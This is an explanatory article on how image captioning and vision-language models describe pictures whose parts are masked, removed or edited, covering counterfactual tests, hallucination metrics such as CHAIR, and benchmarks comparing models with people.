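# How image-to-text models describe pictures with hidden or edited parts, and what counterfactuals explain about them

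## How a model turns a picture into a sentence, and the ways a picture can be altered

An image captioning model takes a picture and writes a sentence describing it. One early motive for building such models was to help visually impaired people understand the images on web pages. Vision-language models (VLMs) now do much of this work. They take images and text as input, respond in text, and can do many tasks besides captioning.

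Both kinds of system can describe ordinary photographs well, but they do worse when someone has covered or edited part of the photograph. They then sometimes name a person or object that usually appears in such a scene but is not in the picture. Researchers therefore alter pictures on purpose to test whether a word in the description depends on what the image contains. An altered picture can also supply a counterfactual explanation, which accounts for an output by stating how it would have differed if the input had been different.

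Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) open *See or Guess* with a photograph of a bicycle by a river. The captioning model BLIP describes the original image accurately. When they black out the bicycle or turn it into a tree, BLIP wrongly mentions a man, in sentences such as "A man sitting on a bench in front of a river." They suggest that men and rivers appear together so often in the training data that the river alone is enough to make BLIP produce the word "man."

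### From pixels to words

A captioning model needs an encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which turns those vectors into text. Most current encoders begin by cutting the picture into square patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches (*Beyond Token Stacking*, 2026), so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in patches of 16 gives 196. The encoder converts each patch to a vector and passes them all through layers of self-attention, an operation in which every vector takes in information from the others. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the resulting vectors carry both local detail and global structure. If a patch in a picture of a river bank is blacked out, its final vector can therefore still contain information about the bank around it.

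The vectors then go to the decoder. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL models, a small network converts them to the right format, and they enter the language model's context like word embeddings, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

The decoder writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) lays out the loop. From the image and the prefix (the tokens already written) the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the prefix and starts again, until it picks a special stop token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole sentence S for an image I is the product of the steps:

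$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(s_j \mid I, s_{<j})$$

Here L is the number of tokens, s_j is the token at position j and s_<j is the prefix before it. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "man" 0.3 after "A", and "sitting" 0.2 after "A man", then the opening "A man sitting" has probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. (The numbers are invented.)

A model can choose each token by greedy search, which takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. Beam search instead keeps the k most probable partial sentences at every step and extends them all. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) used beam search with k = 20 and found that greedy search scored about two points lower on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions.

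Their model was an early neural captioner and gave the image to the decoder only once, before the first word. Three later captioners supply much of the evidence on altered pictures:

- ClipCap takes the output of CLIP, an image encoder whose developers trained it to match pictures with texts, and maps it to a handful of vectors that stand before the caption in the language model GPT-2. *ClipCap* (2021) calls these image vectors the "prefix", a different use of the word from the one above.
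- BLIP has an encoder and a decoder that learned from web images. Its developers, as *BLIP* (2022) reports, added synthetic captions to the web data and filtered out noisy ones.
- BLIP2 connects an image encoder to a large language model. In the version that Cao and colleagues tested, both of these parts stay fixed during training, and the whole has a little over three billion parameters.

Today's general VLMs are closest in design to BLIP2. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual convergence on one design, in which a pretrained vision encoder feeds a pretrained language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models with this design. Their language models have 2 to 235 billion parameters, and a connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one vector. The error rates of today's VLMs can't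 be inferred from BLIP's, but they also write token by token from an image and a prefix.

### What training rewards

The standard training objective comes straight from the formula. For each training picture there is a caption that a person wrote, and training adjusts the model to make that caption probable, by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(s_j \mid I, s_{<j})$$

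Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten river pictures in the training set have captions beginning "A man" and the rest have captions beginning "A bicycle". One model detects the man in the picture and gives "man" a probability of 0.9. Another detects only the river and gives "man" 0.9 because that is how river captions usually begin. On a picture with a man in it, both have a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.105, because the loss depends only on the probability of the right word, not on which pixels produced it.

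On the tenth picture, the guessing model gave the right word a probability of only 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. Its average loss over all ten pictures is 0.325, while a model that read the right word off every picture with certainty would have a loss of zero. Likelihood training therefore favours observation, but only to the extent that guessing fails. If the association held in 99 pictures out of 100, the average loss from guessing would drop to 0.056, and training would do little to make the model use the person's pixels.

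Lee and Hwang (2026) go further in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, arguing that a model has no incentive to tell visual evidence from patterns in text because training gives every token equal weight. Their own measurements show that "no incentive" is too strong. Using the open VLM LLaVA-1.5, they compared the loss on each token with the clear picture and with a blurred version. The clear picture lowered the loss by 6.08 for "black", making the word more than 400 times as probable, and by 3.59 for "white", but by only 0.03 for "a" and 0.01 for "of". Models do learn to use the image for words that text cannot predict. The problem is with words that text or scenery predicts fairly well.

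Human captions make this worse, since they contain guesses too. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, noticed that annotators will call a snowboarder a "man" even when nothing visible shows the person's gender. For that picture, the loss is lower for a model that guesses "man" than for one that writes "person". In a related argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the training and grading of text-only models both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

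During training, the prefix consists of the annotator's words, but when the model is in use, it consists of the words the model has already generated, including any mistakes.

### Two routes to the same word

The picture can affect a word in two ways. Its pixels can raise the word's probability directly, or they can change an earlier word in the prefix, which makes the later word more likely. Cao and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, with one arrow from image to word and a second path through the prefix. The total effect of altering the image includes both paths, while the natural direct effect includes only the first.

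In BLIP's caption, "man" is the second word, and the prefix at that point is just "A". "River" comes at the end, so if the river made "man" more likely, it did so through its pixels. "A man" is also a common way to begin any caption. Beam search blurs the order slightly, because later words affect which partial captions are kept. By the time BLIP reaches "bench", the prefix is "A man sitting on a", and a language model would probably rank "bench" high even without the picture.

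A word can depend directly on the image and still be wrong because it depends on the wrong part. A correct word can also depend on the wrong part, which Burns and colleagues call being "right for the wrong reasons". One of their baseline models named a person's gender correctly without relying on the region that showed the person.

The prefix, the text a model has already written, can affect the words that follow. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) compared a captioning model with a copy that they prevented from naming absent objects. Once the unrestricted model had named one, its later words differed from the copy's 47.3% of the time, and one false object could lead to another, such as a "cat" to a "chair". *Revisit What You See* (2025) finds that in more recent VLMs, too, the false object scores higher than the true ones at the steps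 where a caption goes wrong, even with the image present. Earlier steps can also affect later ones through more than the visible text. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports that two runs with identical prefixes can depend on the image to different degrees, depending on whether the model had access to it while processing the question.

The second route exists because the model writes its words in order. Some captioning models produce all their words in parallel instead. *Bounding and Filling* (2023) gives the formula for these models, in which each factor, p(s_j | I), depends on the image but not on earlier words, so a false "cat" cannot cause a false "chair".

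### Four ways to alter a picture

Researchers use the term "counterfactual images" for the results of several quite different operations. These operations remove different information, and a careful person would caption the resulting images differently.

**Covering a region.** The experimenter lays a mask over part of the image. Cao and colleagues pick a phrase from the human caption, look up the labelled boxes that go with it and paint them all black. A box also covers some background, so one over the bicycle hides the bank behind the wheels. Burns and colleagues instead fill the exact silhouette of a person with the average colour of the image, which hides the clothes and face but leaves the outline. Both methods remove what was in the region but leave its surroundings, and a viewer can still tell that something is hidden, where it is and roughly how big it is. A black rectangle is also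 a visible object itself, and a rare one in photographs. On one picture where masks hid two women at a table, a version of BLIP with extra training described a couple of black screens on a counter. Cao and colleagues count that caption as faithful, and it does literally describe the masked picture.

**Removing an object.** Inpainting software fills the region with generated pixels that continue the surroundings, so more grass and water replace the bicycle. If this works well, it leaves no sign that an object was ever there. The river and the path remain, perhaps with a shadow or reflection that the software missed. A person shown only this version would have no reason to mention a gap. Any caption that still names a bicycle is based on the scene around it.

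**Replacing an object** means generating pixels that show something else in its place, such as a tree where the bicycle was. The surroundings stay the same, but the new object brings its own associations. Cao and colleagues used an image generator to put a feather into a picture of a field, and BLIP2 described a person flying a kite. An error on a replaced picture can therefore come from the old surroundings or the new object, and the caption alone doesn't show which.

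**An edit can change one attribute or part**, such as turning the red bicycle blue or removing a wheel. Almost every word of the old caption remains true, so the error is easy to miss. Lee and Hwang illustrate this with separate photographs rather than edits of a single one. They took a sentence about a white cat sitting on the floor next to its bowl and measured how much each photograph lowered the model's average loss per token, compared with a blurred image. The matching photograph lowered it by 0.923, and one with a cat of the wrong colour still lowered it by 0.409. Only a picture of a dog made the sentence less probable, raising the loss by 0.520. Because the loss is averaged over the sentence, the words that fit can mask one wrong adjective.

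### Hallucination, and how CHAIR counts it

In image captioning, a hallucination is a statement that the image does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. The same words can be either, depending on the image. If BLIP's caption mentions a man when a black patch covers the bicycle, the hallucination is extrinsic, because a man could be behind the patch. If the caption mentions a man when a tree stands in full view and nothing is hidden, the hallucination is intrinsic. The survey adds that extrinsic hallucinations are sometimes true. For example, a caption that names a masked bicycle is correct about the original scene but unsupported by the image the model received.

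The usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one example, a model writes that a woman is talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the picture has no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is absent, so the per-object score is 1/3, or 0.33, and the per-sentence score is 1.00. Over several captions, the per-sentence score can change while the per-object score stays the same. If four captions mention ten objects and two are absent, the per-object score is 2/10 = 0.20. The per-sentence score is 1/4 = 0.25 if both errors are in one caption and 2/4 = 0.50 if they are in two.

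To decide which objects are in a picture, Rohrbach and colleagues combine the object labels from MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, with the objects mentioned in human captions of the same picture. Using either source alone inflated the error rates, because the labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave things out of captions. A synonym list maps "player" to "person", and a special rule keeps a hot dog from counting as a dog. The measure covers only 80 kinds of object, which don't include rivers or trees, and it doesn't count getting a bicycle's colour wrong as an error.

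CHAIR has to be changed for masked pictures because its stored labels describe the original image, so it would count a hidden bicycle as present. Cao and colleagues redefine the per-sentence form as the share of captions that name the masked phrase. Lower is still better, but the new score is narrower because it checks only for that phrase. With the bicycle masked, BLIP's sentence about a man on a bench passes because it does not contain the word "bicycle".

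## Hidden regions: what people do and what models do

Suppose a photograph shows a man on a pavement holding a taut leash that runs towards the ground and disappears behind a black mask. A captioning model writes "A man walking a dog." Whether the model has done well depends on what the tester wanted from it. Researchers who study masked pictures differ on this, and often don't state what they want.

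Three standards are in use. Under the visible-only standard, a caption should mention nothing that the altered image doesn't show. Cao and colleagues applied this standard when they counted the captions that name a masked phrase. Under the standard of warranted inference, a caption may also mention something hidden if the visible part gives good evidence for it, as a taut leash does for a dog. Under the recovery standard, a caption of the altered image should match a caption of the original, whatever the visible evidence. If the mask covers a brown spaniel, three possible captions fare as follows:

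| Caption | Visible-only | Warranted inference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A man holding a leash" | correct | correct, but omits the dog | incomplete |
| "A man walking a dog" | hallucination | correct | correct |
| "A man walking a brown spaniel" | hallucination | unsupported | correct |

If the man was in fact walking a goat, "a dog" fails the recovery standard but is still the sensible inference.

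Real captions divide in the same way. The human caption of one photograph that Cao and colleagues used mentions a small dog standing behind a camera. BLIP captioned the masked version "A camera with a flash attached to it", which may well describe what is visible but does not recover the original. Another photograph shows a blond woman in a black cycling outfit getting on a bicycle. ClipCap's caption for the masked version put her in a pink shirt, and a copy of ClipCap with extra training put her in a white tank top. Both details fail every standard, because the outfit was black and nothing in the picture suggested pink or white.

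The same model can score differently depending on the standard used. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), a VLM receives one object on a masked background and has to pick which of eight kinds of scene it came from. A strict score counts only the actual kind of scene as correct, while a relaxed score counts any kind in which the dataset shows that object at least once. A model that answers "kitchen" for a kettle photographed in an office would fail on the strict score but could pass on the relaxed one. The relaxed score is a lenient form of warranted inference, since a single picture of a kettle in a bathroom would make "bathroom" an acceptable answer.

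Some test designers avoid the dispute by making the hidden part possible to deduce. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) uses simulated stacks of cubes, boxes and cans, and a stack contains a hidden object only if something visible would fall without it.

### Seeing partly hidden things as whole

People constantly see partly hidden objects as complete. *Image Amodal Completion* (2022), a survey, follows the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa in calling this amodal completion. According to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, it happens automatically and early in the visual system, perhaps as early as V1, the first cortical area to process visual input. The viewer perceives the whole shape without seeing the missing part. One of the tests in *MindSet* comes from an experiment with notched squares. When a white disc sits in the notch, people see a full square behind it. VGG-16,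 an older image classifier, showed no evidence of doing the same.

The dog on the leash is a different case, because no part of the dog is visible. The viewer can't fill it in by extending visible edges and has to infer it from knowing what leashes are for. Researchers call both cases "amodal", although a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) had 27 people and 24 neural networks sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog and car. Circular masks left 7% to 100% of each picture visible. Several networks outscored the people at this narrow task when the pictures were masked, most clearly networks trained on images paired with text.

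The conditions favoured the networks, since people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The networks were also classifiers with a fixed list of answers, not models that write captions. Their mistakes only partly resembled human ones. In the best two networks, the pattern of confusions matched that of people about half as well as people matched one another. Networks trained on images alone often answered "clock" or "bottle", which look a little like the circular masks.

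*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that general VLMs, compared with people, did significantly worse on tests of overlap and occlusion than on plain recognition of outlines and silhouettes. This may partly be because they have trouble working out which surface is in front. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Herrington and Swift (2026) tested blur along the edge where one object covers another, a depth cue that people use without effort. The models made systematic errors, probably because a verbal rule that sharp edges mean closer objects overrode what the image showed.

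Models do better with language about hidden parts. *Bridging Perception and Language* (Watahiki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) tested how VLMs interpret sentences that report amodal completion. Many did about as well as people overall, though their accuracy varied with the type of object. This verbal knowledge can also help reconstruct objects. In *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026), a VLM describes the covered region to guide the reconstruction. CLIP recognised the resulting objects better than those completed by earlier methods.

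### People and models describing the same masked scenes

In *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI*, Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein (2021) gave people and a captioning model the same masked pictures. They chose 46 film stills of human behaviour that takes some reasoning to describe, and covered a third of each still with a soft-edged black mask in one of three positions. Forty-five people in the United States wrote descriptions. Each person saw only one version of each still, so every version got about 15 descriptions. The model, OSCAR, dated from 2020 and was trained on 6.5 million pairs of text and images. It wrote one caption per version.

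Murlidaran and colleagues measured how much the masks changed the descriptions using BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two sentences. On their scale, randomly paired sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Human descriptions of the masked stills scored 0.27 on average against descriptions of the unmasked stills, and OSCAR's scored 0.42. They concluded that the masks affected OSCAR less than they affected people.

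The two scores are not directly comparable. The human score compares each description with five that other people wrote of the unmasked still, while OSCAR's score compares its caption with its own earlier caption. Even with nothing hidden, people's descriptions of the same picture agreed at only 0.36 on the wider set of 500 stills, whereas an OSCAR caption compared with itself scores 1. Masking therefore lowered agreement from roughly 0.36 to 0.27 for people and from 1 to 0.42 for OSCAR. The human baseline is approximate because it comes from the 500 stills, not the 46, but on this reading the model's wording changed far more than people's did. A fairer test would compare OSCAR's captions of the masked stills with other models' captions of the unmasked ones.

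Murlidaran and colleagues also checked whether masking affected the same stills in people and in OSCAR. When they split the people at random into two groups and averaged each group's scores for each still, the averages correlated at 0.87. The correlation between people and OSCAR was 0.045, which is not significantly different from zero.

This gap probably reflects a real difference but may overstate its size. Both groups of people were scored against the same five reference descriptions, so a still with oddly worded references would lower both groups' scores even without a mask. OSCAR was scored against its own reference and had only three captions per still. Scores based on so few captions are noisy, which lowers any correlation.

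The experiment doesn't show whether people succeed where the model fails, because it measured how similar the descriptions were, not whether they were true. Taken at face value, the scores mean that people did worse than OSCAR under the recovery standard. Under the visible-only standard, a description should usually change when a third of the scene is hidden, but the changed description can also contain newly invented details. The data do suggest that people agree with one another about which masked stills resemble their original descriptions.

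Individual descriptions show people going beyond the picture as well. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) prints several for a still in which people flee a burning town and a woman looks back. With one region masked, a person described "a woman looking to the right in the middle of a busy street." This description leaves out the fire, and "busy street" is a reasonable inference but misdescribes the original. With another region masked, a person wrote that a worried woman was watching her neighbours' homes burn and hoping that everyone had survived. The picture could not show whose homes they were or what she hoped. The 2023 version of Google's Gemini described that picture less speculatively, as a woman watching people flee a burning building. A captioning model from 2017 described a woman sitting in a room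 with a cell phone.

The same study repeated the masking test on a larger scale, with 100 film stills, 100 MSCOCO photographs, 60 people and nine models, the latest of them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. For each picture, Murlidaran and Eckstein measured how much each of the three masks changed the descriptions. They recorded a "spatial dependence error" when the correlation between a model's pattern across the masks and the human pattern was more than two standard deviations below the correlation among people. Each correlation rests on only three points, one per mask, so the result for any single picture is noisy.

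These errors became less common over the decade on the film stills but stayed about as common on the MSCOCO photographs. The newest models made almost no other kinds of error on unmasked pictures, but they still sometimes relied on different regions from people. A description can still be good when this happens. Descriptions with a spatial dependence error had an average similarity of 0.56 to the best human description, compared with 0.38 for those with a hallucination and 0.71 for those with no error.

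Murlidaran and Eckstein told the newer models to make their "best guess of what might be happening". A model that fills in the hidden third is following that instruction, so these results are weak evidence of how often such models hallucinate when a user only asks for a description. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, seem to be the newest models in any published comparison with people on masked scenes.

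### When a stable caption counts as a strength

In *Cognitive resilience*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2024) judged captions by the recovery standard. They covered parts of 60 pictures with randomly placed squares, using ten pictures from each of six datasets that ranged from everyday photographs to Pokémon. The squares were black, white or grey and 4 to 256 pixels wide, and the share of each picture they covered rose in steps of 5%. BLIP, LLaVA, GIT and a captioner that joins an image encoder to GPT-2 wrote the captions. A text-similarity model then compared each caption with the caption of the unmasked picture.

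Captions stayed close to the original as long as the important parts of the picture remained visible, and they generally became less like it as the squares covered more. Du and colleagues treat this stability as a skill. Murlidaran and colleagues found that OSCAR's captions appeared to change little, and took this as a sign that the model reasons less well than people.

Both readings can be right, depending on what the mask hides. If 4-pixel squares cover 30% of a dog, most of the dog still shows, and "dog" describes visible pixels. If one 256-pixel square covers the whole dog, the word has to come from the surroundings or habit. The similarity score is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a high score whether the model robustly recognized the dog or made a lucky guess.

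Du and colleagues go further and count new details that a model mentions because of masking as a benefit. They concede that some of these details are wrong and speculative. Under the visible-only standard, any that the masked picture doesn't show are hallucinations. Du and colleagues also found that the colour of the squares alone could lead a model to mention things that were not in the picture, which is a problem for using masks in research.

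### Counting what a box hides

Questions with a checkable answer avoid much of this ambiguity. In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) built a test from pictures of objects in regular patterns, such as cans in a grid. They covered some of the objects with a black box and asked the model for the total, telling it to assume that the pattern continues behind the box. Together, the pattern and the instruction justify inferring how many objects are hidden. They point out that a random pile of coins wouldn't work, since the covered part might hold as many coins as the rest or none at all.

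The test has 924 real photographs, with an average of about 61 objects of which 14 are hidden, and 1,250 synthetic images of 5 to 15 dots or squares. The error measure is the symmetric mean percent error, which is the average over all images of a per-image error e. For a true count y and a model's answer ŷ, that error is the gap between the two as a percentage of their sum:

$$e = 100 \times \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{y + \hat{y}}$$

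For one photograph of 19 bottle caps, GPT-4o answered 23. The error is the difference between the two numbers divided by their sum, which here is 4/42, or 9.5%. A reply without a usable number counts as a 100% error.

Three undergraduates who had never seen the task provided the human baseline on 100 photographs and 100 synthetic images. Their error was 3.79% on the photographs and 0.92% on the synthetic images. On the same images, GPT-4o's error was 14.09% and 8.40%. The average error across GPT-4o, InternVL2, Molmo and Qwen2-VL was 26.83% and 15.00%.

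These figures depend on both counting what is visible and inferring what isn't. To separate the two skills, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models extra help with the full set of photographs. They left out Molmo because its prompt limit would have cut the lists of coordinates short.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | InternVL2 | Qwen2-VL | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph without a box | 13.34 | 26.17 | 18.96 | 19.49 |
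| Photograph with the box | 14.75 | 32.90 | 29.33 | 25.66 |
| Box, plus coordinates of the visible objects | 9.20 | 25.13 | 17.70 | 17.34 |
| Box, plus coordinates of all objects | 2.93 | 17.48 | 9.62 | 10.01 |
| Box region filled in by an image generator | 15.89 | 31.12 | 22.64 | 23.22 |

The average error is already 19.49% without the box, about three quarters of the error with it. For GPT-4o, the box adds only 1.41 points. Much of the gap between people and models on this test is therefore due to the models' weaker counting.

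Inferring the hidden objects is also a problem. Giving the model the visible objects' positions lowers the average error by 8.32 points, and adding the hidden objects' positions lowers it by another 7.33. With every position listed, the model only has to count them, so the remaining 10.01% error comes from miscounting. These figures don't perfectly separate errors in seeing from errors in inferring, because coordinates also turn the pattern into an arithmetic problem, which may make the hidden part easier to infer. Filling in the box with generated pixels helped less, partly because the generator sometimes continued the pattern wrongly.

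The errors can't come mainly from a failure to recognise the pattern either. The four models correctly identified synthetic arrangements as rectangles, triangles or circles 80.39% of the time without the box and 69.41% with it, while random guessing would give about 33%. Their counting errors grew with the number of hidden objects but depended less on the total number. GPT-4o answered 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, and InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL answered 5 and 10 too often. Round numbers are unusually common in online text, so these answers may be the same kind of guess as BLIP's man by the river.

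CountGD, a specialised counting program, counts only visible objects. On 149 photographs that it had not trained on, its error rose from 3.15% without the box to 10.34% with it, but even with the box it beat all four VLMs. When Pothiraj and colleagues gave the VLMs CountGD's count of the visible objects, the VLMs improved considerably but still did worse overall than CountGD alone. On average, the VLMs would have done better to repeat that count than to add their own estimate of what the box hid.

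A counting model can be trained to allow for hidden objects. In *Counting Through Occlusion*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025) extended CountGD with a component that reconstructs the features of the covered region. Their system cut the mean absolute error on the CAPTURE photographs by 28.79%, though an error measure that gives more weight to large misses fell only from 41.62 to 41.31. They also trained and tested it on irregular scenes, where no pattern extends behind the mask. A good estimate for these scenes has to rely partly on how densely such objects are usually packed, so the test is closer to the recovery standard than to warranted inference.

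All four VLMs in the original test date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published CAPTURE scores for newer ones. Better prompting may reduce the counting half of the problem. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that state-of-the-art VLMs often match or beat specialised counters when prompted to locate each object before counting.

### Noticing that something is hidden

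The CAPTURE prompt mentions the box, but everyday pictures come with no such warning, so a viewer has to notice that one thing covers another. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with a benchmark called O-Bench. They started from photographs in which the target object was fully visible and pasted in a generated object that suited the scene, such as a sailboat in front of a building, so they knew exactly what it covered, if anything. The benchmark has 1,365 images and 4,588 multiple-choice questions of five types.

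They put these questions to 22 models. Three volunteers answered 500 questions each as the human baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

| Question | Chance | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 50 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 76.8 |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 72.6 |
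| Which description fits the complete object? | 25 | 91.3 | 66.3 | 53.5 |
| What follows from the complete object (for example, how many tyres does the truck have)? | 25 | 84.0 | 51.1 | 34.2 |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25 | 79.0 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| Average of the five | 35 | 89.6 | 62.2 | 52.7 |

The question about the complete object's description comes closest to captioning. Its four options are similar and differ mainly in how they describe the covered part. People scored 91.3%, which shows that the visible part usually contained enough evidence to choose correctly. When a model answered wrong, it had usually missed an inference that the picture supported.

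The models' accuracy on these questions was 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden, and fell to 36.8% when at least two fifths was hidden. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since a heavily covered object leaves less evidence for people too.

The models also tended to classify partly hidden objects as fully visible. Many scored near chance when asked whether an object was partly covered, and most of the open models detected fewer than half of the covered objects. When the open models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, they underestimated it 61.1% of the time. This failure is compatible with captioning models mentioning men who aren't visible, because a model can mistake the visible part of an object for the whole and still add a person that the scenery suggests.

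Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores only up to a point. InternVL3 averaged 51.2% with 38 billion parameters and 51.0% with 78 billion. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Opus and Doubao Seed 1.6 with and without extended reasoning, which added about five points to each model's score. No O-Bench scores appear to have been published for models newer than this 2025 set.

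Newer benchmarks test reasoning about hidden space rather than covered parts. In the tabletop scenes of *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026), speakers, plants, monitors and storage boxes hide smaller objects. The arrangements vary so that no single visual pattern marks a hidden area. *SceneFunRI* (2026) tests whether a VLM can work out where an unseen object is from a task instruction. The VLMs tested were better at ruling out unlikely places in the visible part of the scene than at locating the object.

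## Edited pictures: removed objects and changed details

If a black mask covers a table and a model mentions an apple on it, the apple may be there under the mask. If software has instead replaced the apple with bare wood, the picture shows that no apple is there, so a model that still mentions one fails the standard of warranted inference as well as the visible-only standard.

A mask removes the pixels that would settle the question, whereas an edited picture still contains them, so a model that describes it wrongly has failed to use them. The encoder may lose the detail when it turns pixels into vectors, or the vectors may carry it and the decoder may write the expected word anyway. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

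Removing an object and changing a detail also lead to different errors. When an object has been removed, a wrong answer describes something that isn't in the picture. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this fabrication. When a detail has been changed, such as a dog given a fifth leg, a wrong answer leaves out something plainly visible and reports how things usually are, which the paper calls "commonsense-driven hallucination".

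### The same question before and after a removal

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, built a test of object removal using 500 MSCOCO photographs. One program outlined an object and an inpainting program removed it. People then rejected poor results or retouched them by hand, because a leftover shadow or cat's tail would be evidence that the object had been there. This process produced 1,727 edited pictures. The model being tested answers questions such as "Is there an apple in this image?" about both the original and the edited version.

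For a removed object the right answers are "yes" before the edit and "no" after it, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| Answer before | Answer after | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true understanding (TU) |
| yes | yes | stubbornness, "yes" form (SBp) |
| no | no | stubbornness, "no" form (SBn) |
| no | yes | ignorance (IG) |

Each measure is the percentage of removed-object questions with that outcome, so the four add up to 100. A fifth measure, indecision (ID), covers questions about objects that the edit did not touch. It is the percentage of these questions that the model answers correctly for one version of the picture and incorrectly for the other.

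Suppose a model is asked whether there is an apple in a photograph of one on a kitchen table, and then asked again after the apple has been edited out. A model that says "yes" whenever it detects a kitchen table is right about the original, but its answer doesn't depend on the apple. A model that always says "no" is right about the edited version without using the picture at all. Each has an ordinary accuracy of 50% on the pair and a TU of zero. Two right answers on a single pair would still be weak evidence that a model's answers depend on the apple, since a model that tossed a coin for each answer would get both right a quarter of the time.

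Moon and colleagues tested six models (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | TU | SBp | SBn | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, 13B | 74.9 | 24.3 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| InstructBLIP, 13B | 71.5 | 11.1 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 7B | 79.7 | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | 82.0 | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
| Shikra, 7B | 84.5 | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
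| mPLUG-Owl2, 7B | 69.1 | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

The larger LLaVA's TU is about what random yes-or-no guessing would produce, but its answers aren't random. It said the object was present in 96.4% of cases before the removal and in 72.2% afterwards. Its overall accuracy of 74.9% looks respectable because most questions concern other objects, many of which were never in the photograph. Shikra did best, possibly because its developers trained it to state where objects are.

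Models make the same mistake when they describe pictures freely. Moon and colleagues removed every person from one photograph, and all the models they show still mentioned people. Yes/no scores predict caption accuracy poorly, though. Shikra had the highest TU but named an absent object in 77.0% of its descriptions, while the smaller InstructBLIP, with a much lower TU, did so in 67.5%.

In the examples that Moon and colleagues print, a standard object detector no longer found the removed objects. CLIP's score for the match between the region and the object's name fell only from 53.7 to 47.9. The drop could be small because faint traces of the object remained or because the encoder infers the object from its surroundings. Surroundings do affect models' answers. When a couch was removed from one scene, Shikra's correct answer about a book became wrong. Researchers also use this effect to rank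 what matters in a scene.

### Counting a fifth leg

When a question mentions an apple, a model that tends to answer "yes" will often say the picture contains one. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* by asking neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

To make the animal pictures, Vo and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known animals, then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and add one leg. People checked the results and kept 91 animals, 23 of them three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. For the six other sets of pictures, they made the logos with image generators and the other five sets with code, which let them control each change exactly.

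Five models answered: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of them had scored 100% on a small set of unedited pictures. On the edited pictures their average accuracy was:

| Pictures | Example of the edit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | a leg added | 2.12 |
| Car and shoe logos | a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13 |
| National flags | a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 |
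| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
| Game boards | a row or column added or removed | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | two "equal" circles made unequal | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |
| Mean of the seven | | 17.05 |

The illusion questions are yes/no, and half of them are about unmodified illusions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without these questions, mean accuracy drops to 11.4%. Across the benchmark, 75.70% of answers matched the usual number or the well-known answer. For the animal pictures, 94.14% of the wrong answers did so.

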